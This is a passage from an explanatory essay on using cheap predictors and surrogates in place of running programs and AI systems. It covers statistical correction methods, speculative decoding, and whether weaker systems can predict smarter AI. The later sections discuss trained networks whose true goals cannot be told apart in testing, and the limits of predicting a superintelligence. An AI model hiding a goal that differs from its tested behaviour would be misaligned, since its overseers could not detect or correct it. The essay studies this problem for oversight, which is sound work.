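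Across all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8 percent of the time with high reasoning and 25.2 percent of the time at the lowest setting. Reasoning is text the model writes before its answer, where it can work through the program line by line. A model that does this is running the program, though much more slowly than a computer would.

One of Chen and colleagues' programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a running total after each character. For the string "01" repeated 501 times, a model could work through all 1,002 updates. It could also infer a shortcut from the totals after the first three pairs, which are 2, 6 and 12 and fit the formula m × (m + 1) for m pairs. The formula gives the answer, 501 × 502 = 251,502, with a single multiplication. The benchmark doesn't show which method a model used, and Chen and colleagues warn that longer runs also differ from shorter ones in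 other ways, such as the size of the numbers.

Even a correct prediction rarely saves computation. A computer finishes those 1,002 updates in well under a second, while the benchmark allowed up to an hour for each answer at the high reasoning setting. When c is larger than C, the surrogate never saves computation, however many times it is used. Answers at the lowest reasoning setting are closer to true shortcuts, but the best model got only a quarter of them right.

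All the models did poorly on some programs. Chen and colleagues included 30 inputs to a single library routine that computes a minimum-cost flow through a network. They asked four questions about each input. The best of the seven model settings answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the other six answered none correctly.

### Predicting whether a program halts

Predictions about halting could be more valuable, because running a program can show that it stops but can't show that it never will. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether each of 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition stops on every possible input. If a model answered no, it also had to describe an endless loop in a form that a program could check.

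Sultan and colleagues score "halts" and "doesn't halt" verdicts separately, from 0 to 1. Each score combines how often the verdict is right with the share of relevant programs the model identifies. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that halt and 0.97 on those that don't. About 66 percent of the programs halt, so always answering "halts" would score 0.79 on programs that halt and 0 on the rest. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 0.73 and 0.49. In *CWM* (2025), the Code World Model, also reasoning before it answered, scored about 0.94 on Python translations of similar programs.

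These results don't conflict with Turing's proof about halting, because the competition's programs were written to test verification tools, not to defeat language models. Results were worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

Proofs were much harder for the models than verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program might run forever, the checker accepted the loop it gave as proof only 41 percent of the time. The only support for the other correct verdicts is the model's record on similar programs. That may not be enough where mistakes are serious, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 2 points for a correct answer that a program halts and deducting 32 for a wrong one.

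### Learned simulators of code and computing clusters

Approximate numbers are easier to predict than exact outputs, and surrogates for them can save a lot of computing. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in its computing clusters. Google also has a simulator that replays the state of a cluster and calculates how much work it gets done per unit of computing resource. Each result takes 1 to 18 hours, and extra machines don't help because the steps must run in order.

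Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, trained a small language model to predict the simulator's results. It has 60 million parameters and learned only from cluster data, with no ordinary text. It takes a long text file describing the hardware, the jobs and the scheduler's settings, and outputs a number digit by digit. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put every case in the right order and around 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. The model averaged about 0.9, with a best result of 0.99.

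The model learned from about a million results that Google had already logged. Producing them just to train the model would have taken at least 114 years of computing, at an hour or more per result. For a cluster the model had not seen before, 512 further examples and a few minutes of training were enough for good predictions. If those examples need fresh simulations, the model starts saving computing time after a little over 512 queries about the new cluster. An untrained model given the same 512 examples did much worse, so what the model had learned about other clusters improved its predictions for the new one.

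In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), Akhauri, Song and colleagues applied the same approach to programs. Their model predicts how much memory a program will use or how fast it will run from its code. For Python solutions to programming problems, the rank correlation between predicted and measured memory use was above 0.9. In one example, the model predicted 5,488 and 10,490 bytes for two solutions that used 5,464 and 9,672.

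The trained model could make 45,000 predictions for about 31 cents, the price of renting a graphics processor for an hour. GPT-5, given about 50 examples of the task in its prompt, cost about that much for a single prediction and was less accurate.

Despite the high overall correlation, the model was less accurate at ranking different solutions to the same problem, which is what a programmer choosing between solutions needs. Within a single problem, the correlation was above 0.54 for only somewhat more than half of the problems. Solutions to one problem often use nearly the same amount of memory, so ranking them requires much finer predictions.

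The model also predicted how accurate small image-recognition networks would be after training, using only descriptions of their designs. Across five families of designs, its average Kendall's tau, another measure of ranking, was 0.46. If there are no ties, this means it put about 73 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. For some families, it had been given only 16 trained networks as examples.

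### Average scores and individual answers

Distillation trains a small model, called the student, to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Developers usually judge a student by its accuracy on a task, but a student used as a surrogate for the teacher has to be judged by how often it gives the same answer as the teacher, including when the teacher is wrong.

Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. They may have missed the same ten questions or entirely different ones. The student's average score predicts the teacher's perfectly in both cases. But if they missed different questions, they disagree on 20 of the 100, so one in five predictions about individual answers is wrong.

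Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how closely a student network matches the teacher it is trained to copy when both have the same design, so that a perfect copy is possible. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a student with enough examples agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images. For a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed far below that level even with many extra images. The extra images brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate, because its differences from the teacher had made it the more accurate of the two. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to training, which failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training images.

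Later studies reached similar results. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between students and teachers always fell short of 100 percent. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty found that distillation improved the average performance of small language models by up to 10 percent. But on mathematical tasks, better-performing students did not generally agree more with their teachers.

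Compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, show the same pattern. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. The typical share of questions that only one model got right was about five times the difference in accuracy.

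Random systems need a different measure of accuracy, because even a perfect copy won't repeat every recorded choice. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for 200 simulated traders, each controlled by a language model. One run of the simulated market covers 102 days and takes 203,100 language-model calls. Training the surrogate on a single recorded run took 28 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It then made 200,000 decisions in 12 minutes, compared with about three hours for the original traders.

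To measure how consistent the traders were, Niu and colleagues had them repeat nearly 2,000 decisions 20 times each. When the traders started again from the day's news, they matched their recorded decision about 79 percent of the time, and the surrogate matched it 73 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent. When both were given the traders' original written analysis, the traders matched the decision 94 percent of the time and the surrogate 91 percent. These tests used the last ten days of the same run, so they don't show how well the surrogate would do in a different market.

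A surrogate can agree with a system on almost every input and still be useless for predicting rare failures. If the system fails on one input in 10,000, a surrogate that never predicts a failure can agree with it 99.99 percent of the time. Engineers who want to predict individual failures need to test the surrogate on inputs where the system failed, and they may have few or none on record.

### Outside the training data

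A surrogate's training data constrains its predictions only for inputs similar to those in the data. Suppose engineers train a surrogate of a flood model on storms of up to 100 millimetres of rain, none of which make the river overflow its banks. The surrogate could learn that each extra 10 millimetres raises the water by 5 centimetres, and pass every test on storms within that range. If the river overflows at 120 millimetres, the rule fails, and the engineers could not have learned this from the test results.

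Predictors of AI systems' scores fail in a similar way when the systems improve. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. The methods use other models' results to choose informative questions or to weight the answers. In one test, the methods were trained on results from the weakest 50 or 70 percent of models and used to predict the scores of the strongest 30 percent. All but one did worse than averaging a model's scores on randomly chosen questions. The exception, which uses the real answers to correct its predictions, did about as well as this average.

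### A successor has no past outputs

A successor has no recorded outputs before it exists, so developers who want to predict its behaviour have to train a surrogate on the outputs of other systems, such as its predecessors or smaller versions of the same design. But a surrogate that perfectly imitates a predecessor is wrong wherever the successor behaves differently, including where it does better. Ruoss and colleagues make a related point about chess, where a network that learns from an engine's ratings is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine.

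Tests on held-back data don't solve this problem, because the held-back outputs also come from earlier systems. The tests measure how well the surrogate predicts those systems. To apply the results to the successor, developers would have to assume that it resembles the earlier systems in the relevant respects.

Once the successor exists, developers can record its outputs and train a surrogate on them. This may save many later runs, but developers must do the first R runs before the surrogate can predict anything, and those may be the runs they most wanted to avoid. If they have only one question about one run, then Q = 1, and a surrogate that needs even one run of the successor uses more computation than it saves.

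Prediction came closest to succeeding with the image-recognition networks, because the predictor ranked designs that nobody had yet trained. But the researchers could draw on hundreds of thousands of small networks and at least a few from the same family. Developers of the largest AI systems have far fewer examples, and each new system may differ from the last in data and training as well as size.

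*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a predictor of benchmark scores on 27 recent AI models. For each model, the predictor used only the scores of models released earlier and a few scores from the new model itself. Those few scores, which required running the new model, improved the predictions more than data from additional older models did.

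## Correcting a cheap predictor with a few real runs

Developers can also use a small number of real runs to measure how far a predictor's average is from the true average. They can then subtract that error and trust the corrected average, even without evidence that the predictor is accurate.

### The correction formula

Let f(x) be the real system's result on input x, and g(x) the predictor's guess. Suppose developers want the average of f, such as the share of tasks the system completes. They take three steps:

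1. They query the predictor on N random inputs and average its guesses.
2. They run the real system on m other random inputs, and query the predictor on those too.
3. They average the differences f − g over the m inputs and add the result to the first average.

estimate = (average of g over N inputs) + (average of f − g over m inputs)

On average, the first term equals the mean of g, and the second equals the mean of f minus the mean of g. The means of g cancel, leaving the mean of f. The argument never assumes that g is accurate, so the estimate is unbiased however bad g is. The two terms use separate inputs, so their variances add:

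variance = Var(g)/N + Var(f − g)/m

Queries take little compute, so N can be large enough to make the first part negligible.

For example, suppose a system completes 60 percent of its tasks and the predictor is wrong on 10 percent of them, equally often in each direction. Plain sampling has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/m = 0.24/m. The difference f − g is +1 for 5 percent of tasks, −1 for another 5 percent and 0 for the rest, so the corrected estimate has a variance of about 0.10/m. A thousand real runs with the correction therefore give about the same precision as 2,400 runs of plain sampling.

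If all the predictor's errors are in one direction, so that it predicts success on 70 percent of tasks, querying it more only makes the wrong estimate more precise. If 1,000 real runs include 98 failures where the predictor had predicted success, and no successes where it had predicted failure, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.098 = 0.602. Its variance is about 0.09/m, slightly lower than before, because errors in one direction vary less around their mean.

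This is an old idea, known in simulation as using a control variate, which is a second quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has an average that is known or easy to find. Here the control variate is the predictor's guess. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) notes that survey statisticians call the formula the difference estimator. The paper extends the method to medians and regression coefficients, and shows how to calculate confidence intervals. For an average, the 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. With 1,000 real runs and 100,000 queries, the first example gives an interval of about ±2.0 percentage points, compared with ±3.0 for plain sampling.

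The guarantee holds only if the predictor was not trained on the m real runs and both sets of inputs come from the distribution developers care about. A predictor trained on those runs would probably fit them better than it fits new inputs, so the correction would be too small.

Researchers now use the correction to evaluate AI systems, with an AI judge scoring many answers and people checking a few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased in this setting for any number of checks. But the formula assumes that developers choose inputs without looking at earlier results, and most published versions make the same assumption, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Developers who choose each input based on the last result need a modified formula.

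### How good the predictor has to be

A bad predictor can't bias the estimate, but it can make it noisier. If g were a coin toss in the example above, f − g would have a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, twice that of plain sampling. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictor a weight λ, so that the estimate becomes λ times the average of g plus the average of f − λg. When N is large, the variance is

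(Var(f) − 2λ Cov(f, g) + λ² Var(g)) / m.

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(f, g)/Var(g), the standard weight for a control variate. It is then Var(f)(1 − ρ²)/m, where ρ is the correlation between f and g. If g is a coin toss, λ is zero and the estimate reduces to plain sampling. In the first example, λ is about 0.79, and the variance falls further, from 0.10/m to 0.09/m. Developers usually have to estimate λ from the real runs, which can add a small bias that disappears as m grows.

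The correction therefore reduces the number of real runs by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that for yes-or-no scores on randomly chosen inputs, no other unbiased method that treats the predictor as a black box can do better. They also prove that if the predictor is right about the system's score no more often than the system succeeds, the factor is at most two, however many queries developers make.

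Suppose a system succeeds on 95 percent of tasks, and a predictor is right about the result 90 percent of the time. If the predictor catches every failure, so that all its errors are false alarms, 1,000 runs combined with its predictions estimate the success rate about as precisely as 1,400 runs alone. If it catches only half the failures, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,100. The predictor is wrong twice as often as the system fails, so most of the failures it predicts don't happen.

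A predictor can agree with a system most of the time and still save no real runs. If the system succeeds 90 percent of the time, a predictor that always predicts success is right 90 percent of the time, but its prediction g is constant, so f − g varies exactly as much as f. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the predictor makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of real runs by at most a factor of 2/ε. To reduce real runs by a factor of 20, the predictor must make at most a tenth as many mistakes as the system.

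They measured the correlations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. With yes-or-no judgements, the largest possible saving was below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

### Intervals for single outputs

The correction estimates an average, but someone who wants to know next spring's flood level needs a range for one output. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, provides one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that the method quantifies an existing predictor's uncertainty without solving the prediction problem again.

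Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe the simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose engineers have 99 real runs of a flood model that the predictor did not train on, and want an interval with 90 percent coverage:

1. They calculate the size of the predictor's error on each run.
2. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 4 centimetres.
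3. For a new storm, they report the predictor's guess plus or minus 4 centimetres.

If the new storm comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The new error therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th error on the list. The same reasoning holds for any predictor and any number of runs, but a poor predictor produces wide intervals.

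The 90 percent coverage is an average over storms, so if one storm in ten is severe, the intervals could be right for every ordinary storm and wrong for every severe one. High coverage also requires many runs. For 99.9 percent coverage, the engineers need at least 999 held-out runs, because with fewer the method returns an infinite interval. An error rate of one in a billion would require about a billion runs.

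### Letting the large model check every token

Speculative decoding uses a fast predictor to guess a language model's next tokens. This doesn't change the output distribution, because the language model checks every guess. The model normally needs one pass through its weights for each token it writes, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. That pass takes little longer than writing one token when the hardware spends most of its time loading weights from memory.

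Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Let q(x) be the probability that a small draft model gives token x, and p(x) the probability that the large model gives it.

1. The small model drafts k tokens.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities for all k positions and the one after them, in a single pass.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
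4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities.

To see why this is exact, suppose only two tokens are possible. The large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts "yes" 80 percent of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so "yes" appears 60 percent of the time. The small model drafts "no" the other 20 percent of the time, and the program always accepts it. The program also rejects a drafted "yes" 20 percent of the time and replaces it with "no", the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does. "No" therefore appears 40 percent of the time, so both tokens appear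 with the large model's probabilities.

An accepted draft produces token x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and a replacement produces it with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x) for any small model, so a bad one slows the process without changing the distribution.

Let a be the chance that the program accepts a drafted token, here 0.8. If this chance is the same at every position and independent of the others, the first i drafts all survive with probability aⁱ. Each check also produces one token from the large model, so the expected number of tokens per check is

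1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a).

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, the number of tokens per check is 3.36. Drafting also takes time, so if one pass of the small model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the speed-up is the number of tokens per check divided by kc + 1. With c = 0.05, the speed-up falls from 3.36 to 2.8.

### Acceptance rates and speed-ups

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on vLLM, software that companies use to serve language models. On school maths problems, a small model's drafts had an acceptance rate of 75 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 81 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the speed-up was much smaller for Qwen, because its draft model took about 37.5 percent as long per pass as the large model, compared with 12.5 percent for Llama. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives a speed-up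 of about 1.4 for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama.

Agreement is lower for other pairs of models. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average acceptance rate of 54 percent when a 1-billion-parameter model drafts for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) compared several drafting methods in *SPEED-Bench*. The results below are averages over 11 kinds of task, with three drafted tokens and 32 requests running at once. EAGLE-3 adds a small trained drafting component to the large model, and some newer models have one built in.

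| Large model | Source of drafts | Tokens per check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | separate 1B model | 2.44 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | EAGLE-3 | 2.44 | 1.90 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | EAGLE-3 | 2.25 | 1.34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | phrases copied from earlier text | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | built in | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | separate 0.6B model | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-Next | built in | 2.81 | 1.20 |

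Copying phrases made GPT-OSS more than three times slower, because the model accepted too few of the copied phrases to make up for the time spent checking them. Drafts were more successful for coding and maths than for role-play, where many continuations are plausible.

Speed-ups also shrink when a server handles many requests at once and has less spare capacity for checking. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) reports smaller speed-ups on well-optimised software than the original EAGLE-3 paper had reported.

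Speculative decoding saves time but uses more arithmetic. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the large model processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens, about 50 percent more work per token than usual. The method can still lower the cost of a response by using hardware that would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that at 80 percent acceptance, a provider could serve Llama 3 70B 66 percent faster for the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

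Speculative decoding is also slightly less exact in practice than in theory. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs sometimes differed from those of ordinary decoding, even when the model always chose its most likely token. They attribute this to rounding and the order of parallel calculations, which also change outputs in ordinary decoding. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes some faster variants that are inexact by design because they accept drafts that the original rule would reject.

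### How agreement decays with length

Without the checks, a small model's text would soon diverge from the large model's. If the two models agree on each token independently with probability a, they agree on n tokens in a row with probability aⁿ. At 80 percent per token, the chance of agreeing on 20 tokens is about 1 percent. At 99.9 percent, the chance of agreeing on 1,000 tokens is about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on all 1,000, the models could disagree on only about one token in 9,500.

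In practice, agreement between the drafter and the model is not independent from token to token. Liu and colleagues found acceptance rates of 92, 68 and 38 percent for the first, second and third tokens drafted by GLM-4.5-Air's built-in drafting component, which is trained mainly to predict one token ahead. But drafts often became more successful later in long reasoning outputs, partly because the model repeated phrases and equations. Abramovich and colleagues found that EAGLE-3 drafts became much less accurate when inputs were longer than those in the drafter's training data.

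These measurements also start each new draft from text that the large model has already corrected, whereas an unchecked predictor has to continue from its own mistakes. If its output controls actions, such as commands that edit files, an early mistake also changes the information it receives next. But a predictor may still estimate a success rate well without reproducing any long output, because two texts can differ in wording and reach the same answer.

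### Rare failures

The correction works poorly when the predictor misses rare failures. Suppose a system f fails on one input in a million and the predictor g never predicts a failure. Then f − g equals f, and the correction is no more accurate than plain sampling. A thousand real runs will almost certainly contain no failure, so the predictor's average and the measured correction are both zero, and so is their sum, the estimate. The estimated variance is also zero, so the confidence interval has zero width even though the estimate is wrong.

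A predictor that catches most failures may still save few real runs if it raises false alarms. If it catches 90 percent of the failures and never raises a false alarm, estimating the failure rate to within 10 percent takes about 10 million real runs instead of 100 million. If it catches the same share but raises a false alarm on one input in 10,000, false alarms outnumber real failures by about 100 to one, and even the best weight λ saves less than 1 percent of the runs.

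Developers can concentrate their real runs on inputs the predictor flags as risky, and give each result less weight to compensate. This works for failures the predictor recognises, but leaves few runs for finding the others. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Pro-Active Inference*, which tests such methods on eight datasets. One dataset contained 142,404 card payments, 223 of them fraudulent, and the methods had to estimate the fraudulent share after checking at most 2.5 percent of the payments.

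When the predictor guided the choice of payments, the 95 percent intervals contained the true share in only 63 to 82 percent of trials. When payments were chosen at random, the intervals contained it in 92 percent of trials, with or without the correction. The predictor had initially given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1 percent, so the guided methods were unlikely to check them. The researchers suspect that samples without these frauds made both the estimated share and its estimated error too small.

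Random runs can at least set an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1,000 random inputs produce no failures, developers can say with 95 percent confidence that it is below about 0.3 percent. That limit is of little help in applications such as autonomous vehicles or medical infrastructure, where even one failure can be unacceptable, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out.

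### Changed conditions and systems that nobody can run

The correction measures the predictor's error only under the conditions of the real runs. Suppose the predictor overestimates a system's success rate by 10 percentage points on the tasks developers tested, but by 30 points on the harder tasks users send later. If developers query the predictor on the new tasks and subtract the old error, the estimate will still be 20 points too high. Conformal intervals fail in the same way, since the new errors may all be larger than those on the sorted list. The method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues can adjust for some changes of distribution, but only if developers know how the distribution has changed or have some real results from the new one.

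If a system is too dangerous to run even once, developers have no real runs with which to correct the predictor. They have only the average of its predictions, and they can't measure the bias in that average by querying the predictor more. They could run the system in a sealed test environment, if that is safe, but they would learn the predictor's error only for that environment.

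## Whether a weaker system can predict a stronger one

Developers who can't safely run a successor have to reason about it from what they already know. A well-known argument suggests that they will learn little this way if the successor is more capable than they are, because anyone who could predict its choices would have to be just as capable.

Vernor Vinge first met the problem while writing science fiction. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and after he attempted something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes other writers who ran into the same "opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine minds greater than their own.

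### The argument from equal capability

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument with chess. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them. The argument needs three premises:

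1. The prediction is exact, and names the choice the agent actually makes every time.
2. The prediction arrives as quickly as the agent's own choice.
3. Anyone who can predict a choice can also make it.

Nearly exact predictions are much less useful than exact ones. Someone who predicts 95 percent of an engine's moves will on average get two wrong in a 40-move game, and will predict every move in only about 13 percent of such games. One bad move can lose a game, so this person may be a far weaker player than the engine, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network was.

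Even equal ability may not be enough for exact prediction, because two equally strong players may choose different moves when several are good. A system can also be hard to predict without being very capable. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might surprise people by searching parts of a problem they rarely consider, even though its results are worse than theirs.

On easy questions, greater capability makes a system more predictable. A child who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can predict a calculator's answer more reliably than a classmate's. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the argument against prediction to domains too complicated for perfect play. That argument doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against any opponent.

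A reader's comment on the same page challenges the premise about speed. A person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict every move without being good at chess. If the program examined 100 million positions per move and each took the person a minute, predicting one move would take about 190 years. The prediction would be exact but too late to use in a timed game. It also wouldn't help developers who want to avoid running a program, because working through it by hand is a way of running it.

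The last premise holds in chess, where anyone who can predict a player's moves can play as well as that player. It also holds when the output is a text, since predicting a proof word for word means writing the proof. But people often want to predict something simpler than the full output. They can predict that a successor will refuse to help design a weapon without knowing how to design one, or that it will solve a maths problem without knowing the solution.

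### Slower predictors and less capable ones

Vinge distinguishes two ways for a mind to surpass ours. A "weakly superhuman" mind works like a human one but faster. An equally capable predictor could in principle follow its reasoning, but if the mind were a million times faster, the predictor would take about 114 years to follow each hour of its thinking. A "strongly superhuman" mind can do things that ours could not do at any speed. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

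Extra time doesn't make up for missing ability unless the predictor has the stronger system's code and can follow it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrate what having the code provides. A ball drops into a box containing an elaborate machine and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone with the machine's full blueprint has only logical uncertainty about which chute the ball will come out of, but the machine may be too complex for them to resolve that uncertainty.

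A specification describes what a system is supposed to do, and many different programs may satisfy it. If two moves both win, knowing only that the program plays to win isn't enough to predict which one it will choose, however long the predictor thinks. The table shows what each kind of predictor could work out. The middle column assumes that the predictor also knows the input and any random seed.

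| Predictor | With the successor's code | With only a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Equally capable but slower | every output, given enough time | good solutions, but perhaps not the ones the successor picks |
| Less capable | every output, but only by carrying out the program step by step; some general facts about the design | the result, if the successor does what the specification requires |

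A neural network's code includes its weights. Nobody can yet deduce a large network's behaviour from its weights, so developers who have the weights but don't run the network can predict its behaviour little better than someone who has only the specification.

### Knowing who will win

A novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be nearly certain that the grandmaster will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but expects to arrive, and would expect the same from any other starting point. This confidence depends on believing that the driver wants to reach the airport and is able to get there.

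Someone can be unsure of every step and still be sure of the result. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random using the probabilities a person would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The person assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

Suppose a game has ten critical positions. In each, two moves look equally good to a novice, but only one keeps a winning position. The novice gives each move a credence of one half, so RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin each time and finds all ten good moves in one game out of 1,024 on average. An engine that can tell the moves apart finds them in every game. The novice doesn't know which moves are good, but knows that the engine's choices all keep the winning position.

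A surprising move from Deep Blue therefore suggests that the person missed a good move, while one from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

Chess ratings are calculated only from the results of games, and they can be used to estimate how well a stronger player will score against a weaker one. Under the usual formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 99 percent. In an interview on *Conversations with Tyler*, Kasparov said that top human players no longer play against machines because "you know the outcome".

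### When the goal or the track record is in doubt

The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* extends the point to AI in general. According to its page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. This prediction helps only if one knows what that outcome is.

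If a passenger is 90 percent sure that the driver is heading for the airport, and the driver reaches any intended destination half the time, the chance of being driven to the airport is 45 percent. With a driver who succeeds 99 percent of the time, it rises to 89 percent. Even a perfect driver can't raise it above 90 percent. Better driving also raises the chance of being taken to a different place the driver intended, from 5 percent to almost 10 percent.

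Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers who train a neural network don't write its goal directly and have to infer it largely from how the network behaves. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every test, the developers can't tell from the results which one the network has. Similarly, someone watching a driver's turns can't tell until the last one whether the driver is heading for the airport or the hotel beside it.

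A short track record is weak evidence of ability, and a successor that nobody has run has no track record. In March 2016, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had won the first two games of a match against a top Go professional, Yudkowsky wrote a post about what superhuman Go play looks like, and published it while AlphaGo was winning the third. A note added to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) concedes that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game at least partly invalidated the post. Three straight wins alone are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a 63 percent chance of losing each game.

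Even someone who understands a system's goal well can predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. In chess only the result matters, but a passenger who is sure of arriving on time may not know whether the driver will run red lights. Knowing the limits on what a system can do helps. Yudkowsky notes that a novice knows a chess program won't reach out and upset the board. For a system that acts in the wider world, nobody has a complete list of possible actions, and some might rely on facts that the predictor doesn't know. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house sees a sketch of an air conditioner but can't tell that it would work, because they don't know the physics.

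### Yampolskiy's claim and the replies

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, but by definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

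The proof assumes all three premises without arguing for them. It shows at most that a person can't match every decision in the time the system takes, so correctly predicting one refusal doesn't contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because a guarantee can cover actions that nobody has predicted. A chess program that only picks from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, even if nobody can predict which move it will pick. Complete safety may be unattainable for other reasons, such as the difficulty of defining it.

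Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to other questions about what programs do. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply to a similar paper, explains that the theorem rules out a general procedure that works for every program. Like the diagonal argument, the theorem doesn't rule out establishing a property of one particular system, and developers might design a system to make that easy.

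Yampolskiy quotes several other replies from people who accept that exact actions are unpredictable and ask what else one could predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could reshape the world to fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the result. This is the airport argument on a larger scale, and it depends just as much on knowing the goal. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some outcomes, which doesn't require knowing the goal but leaves many possibilities.

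*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting indicators such as correctness, safety or response time, along with a system's "validity envelope", the conditions under which it is expected to work properly. A system that fails on 300 of 1,000 tasks is unreliable overall, but if developers can identify 500 of the 1,000 on which it fails only five times, they can use it for tasks of that kind. However, finding the envelope usually requires results from the system itself.

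### Approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

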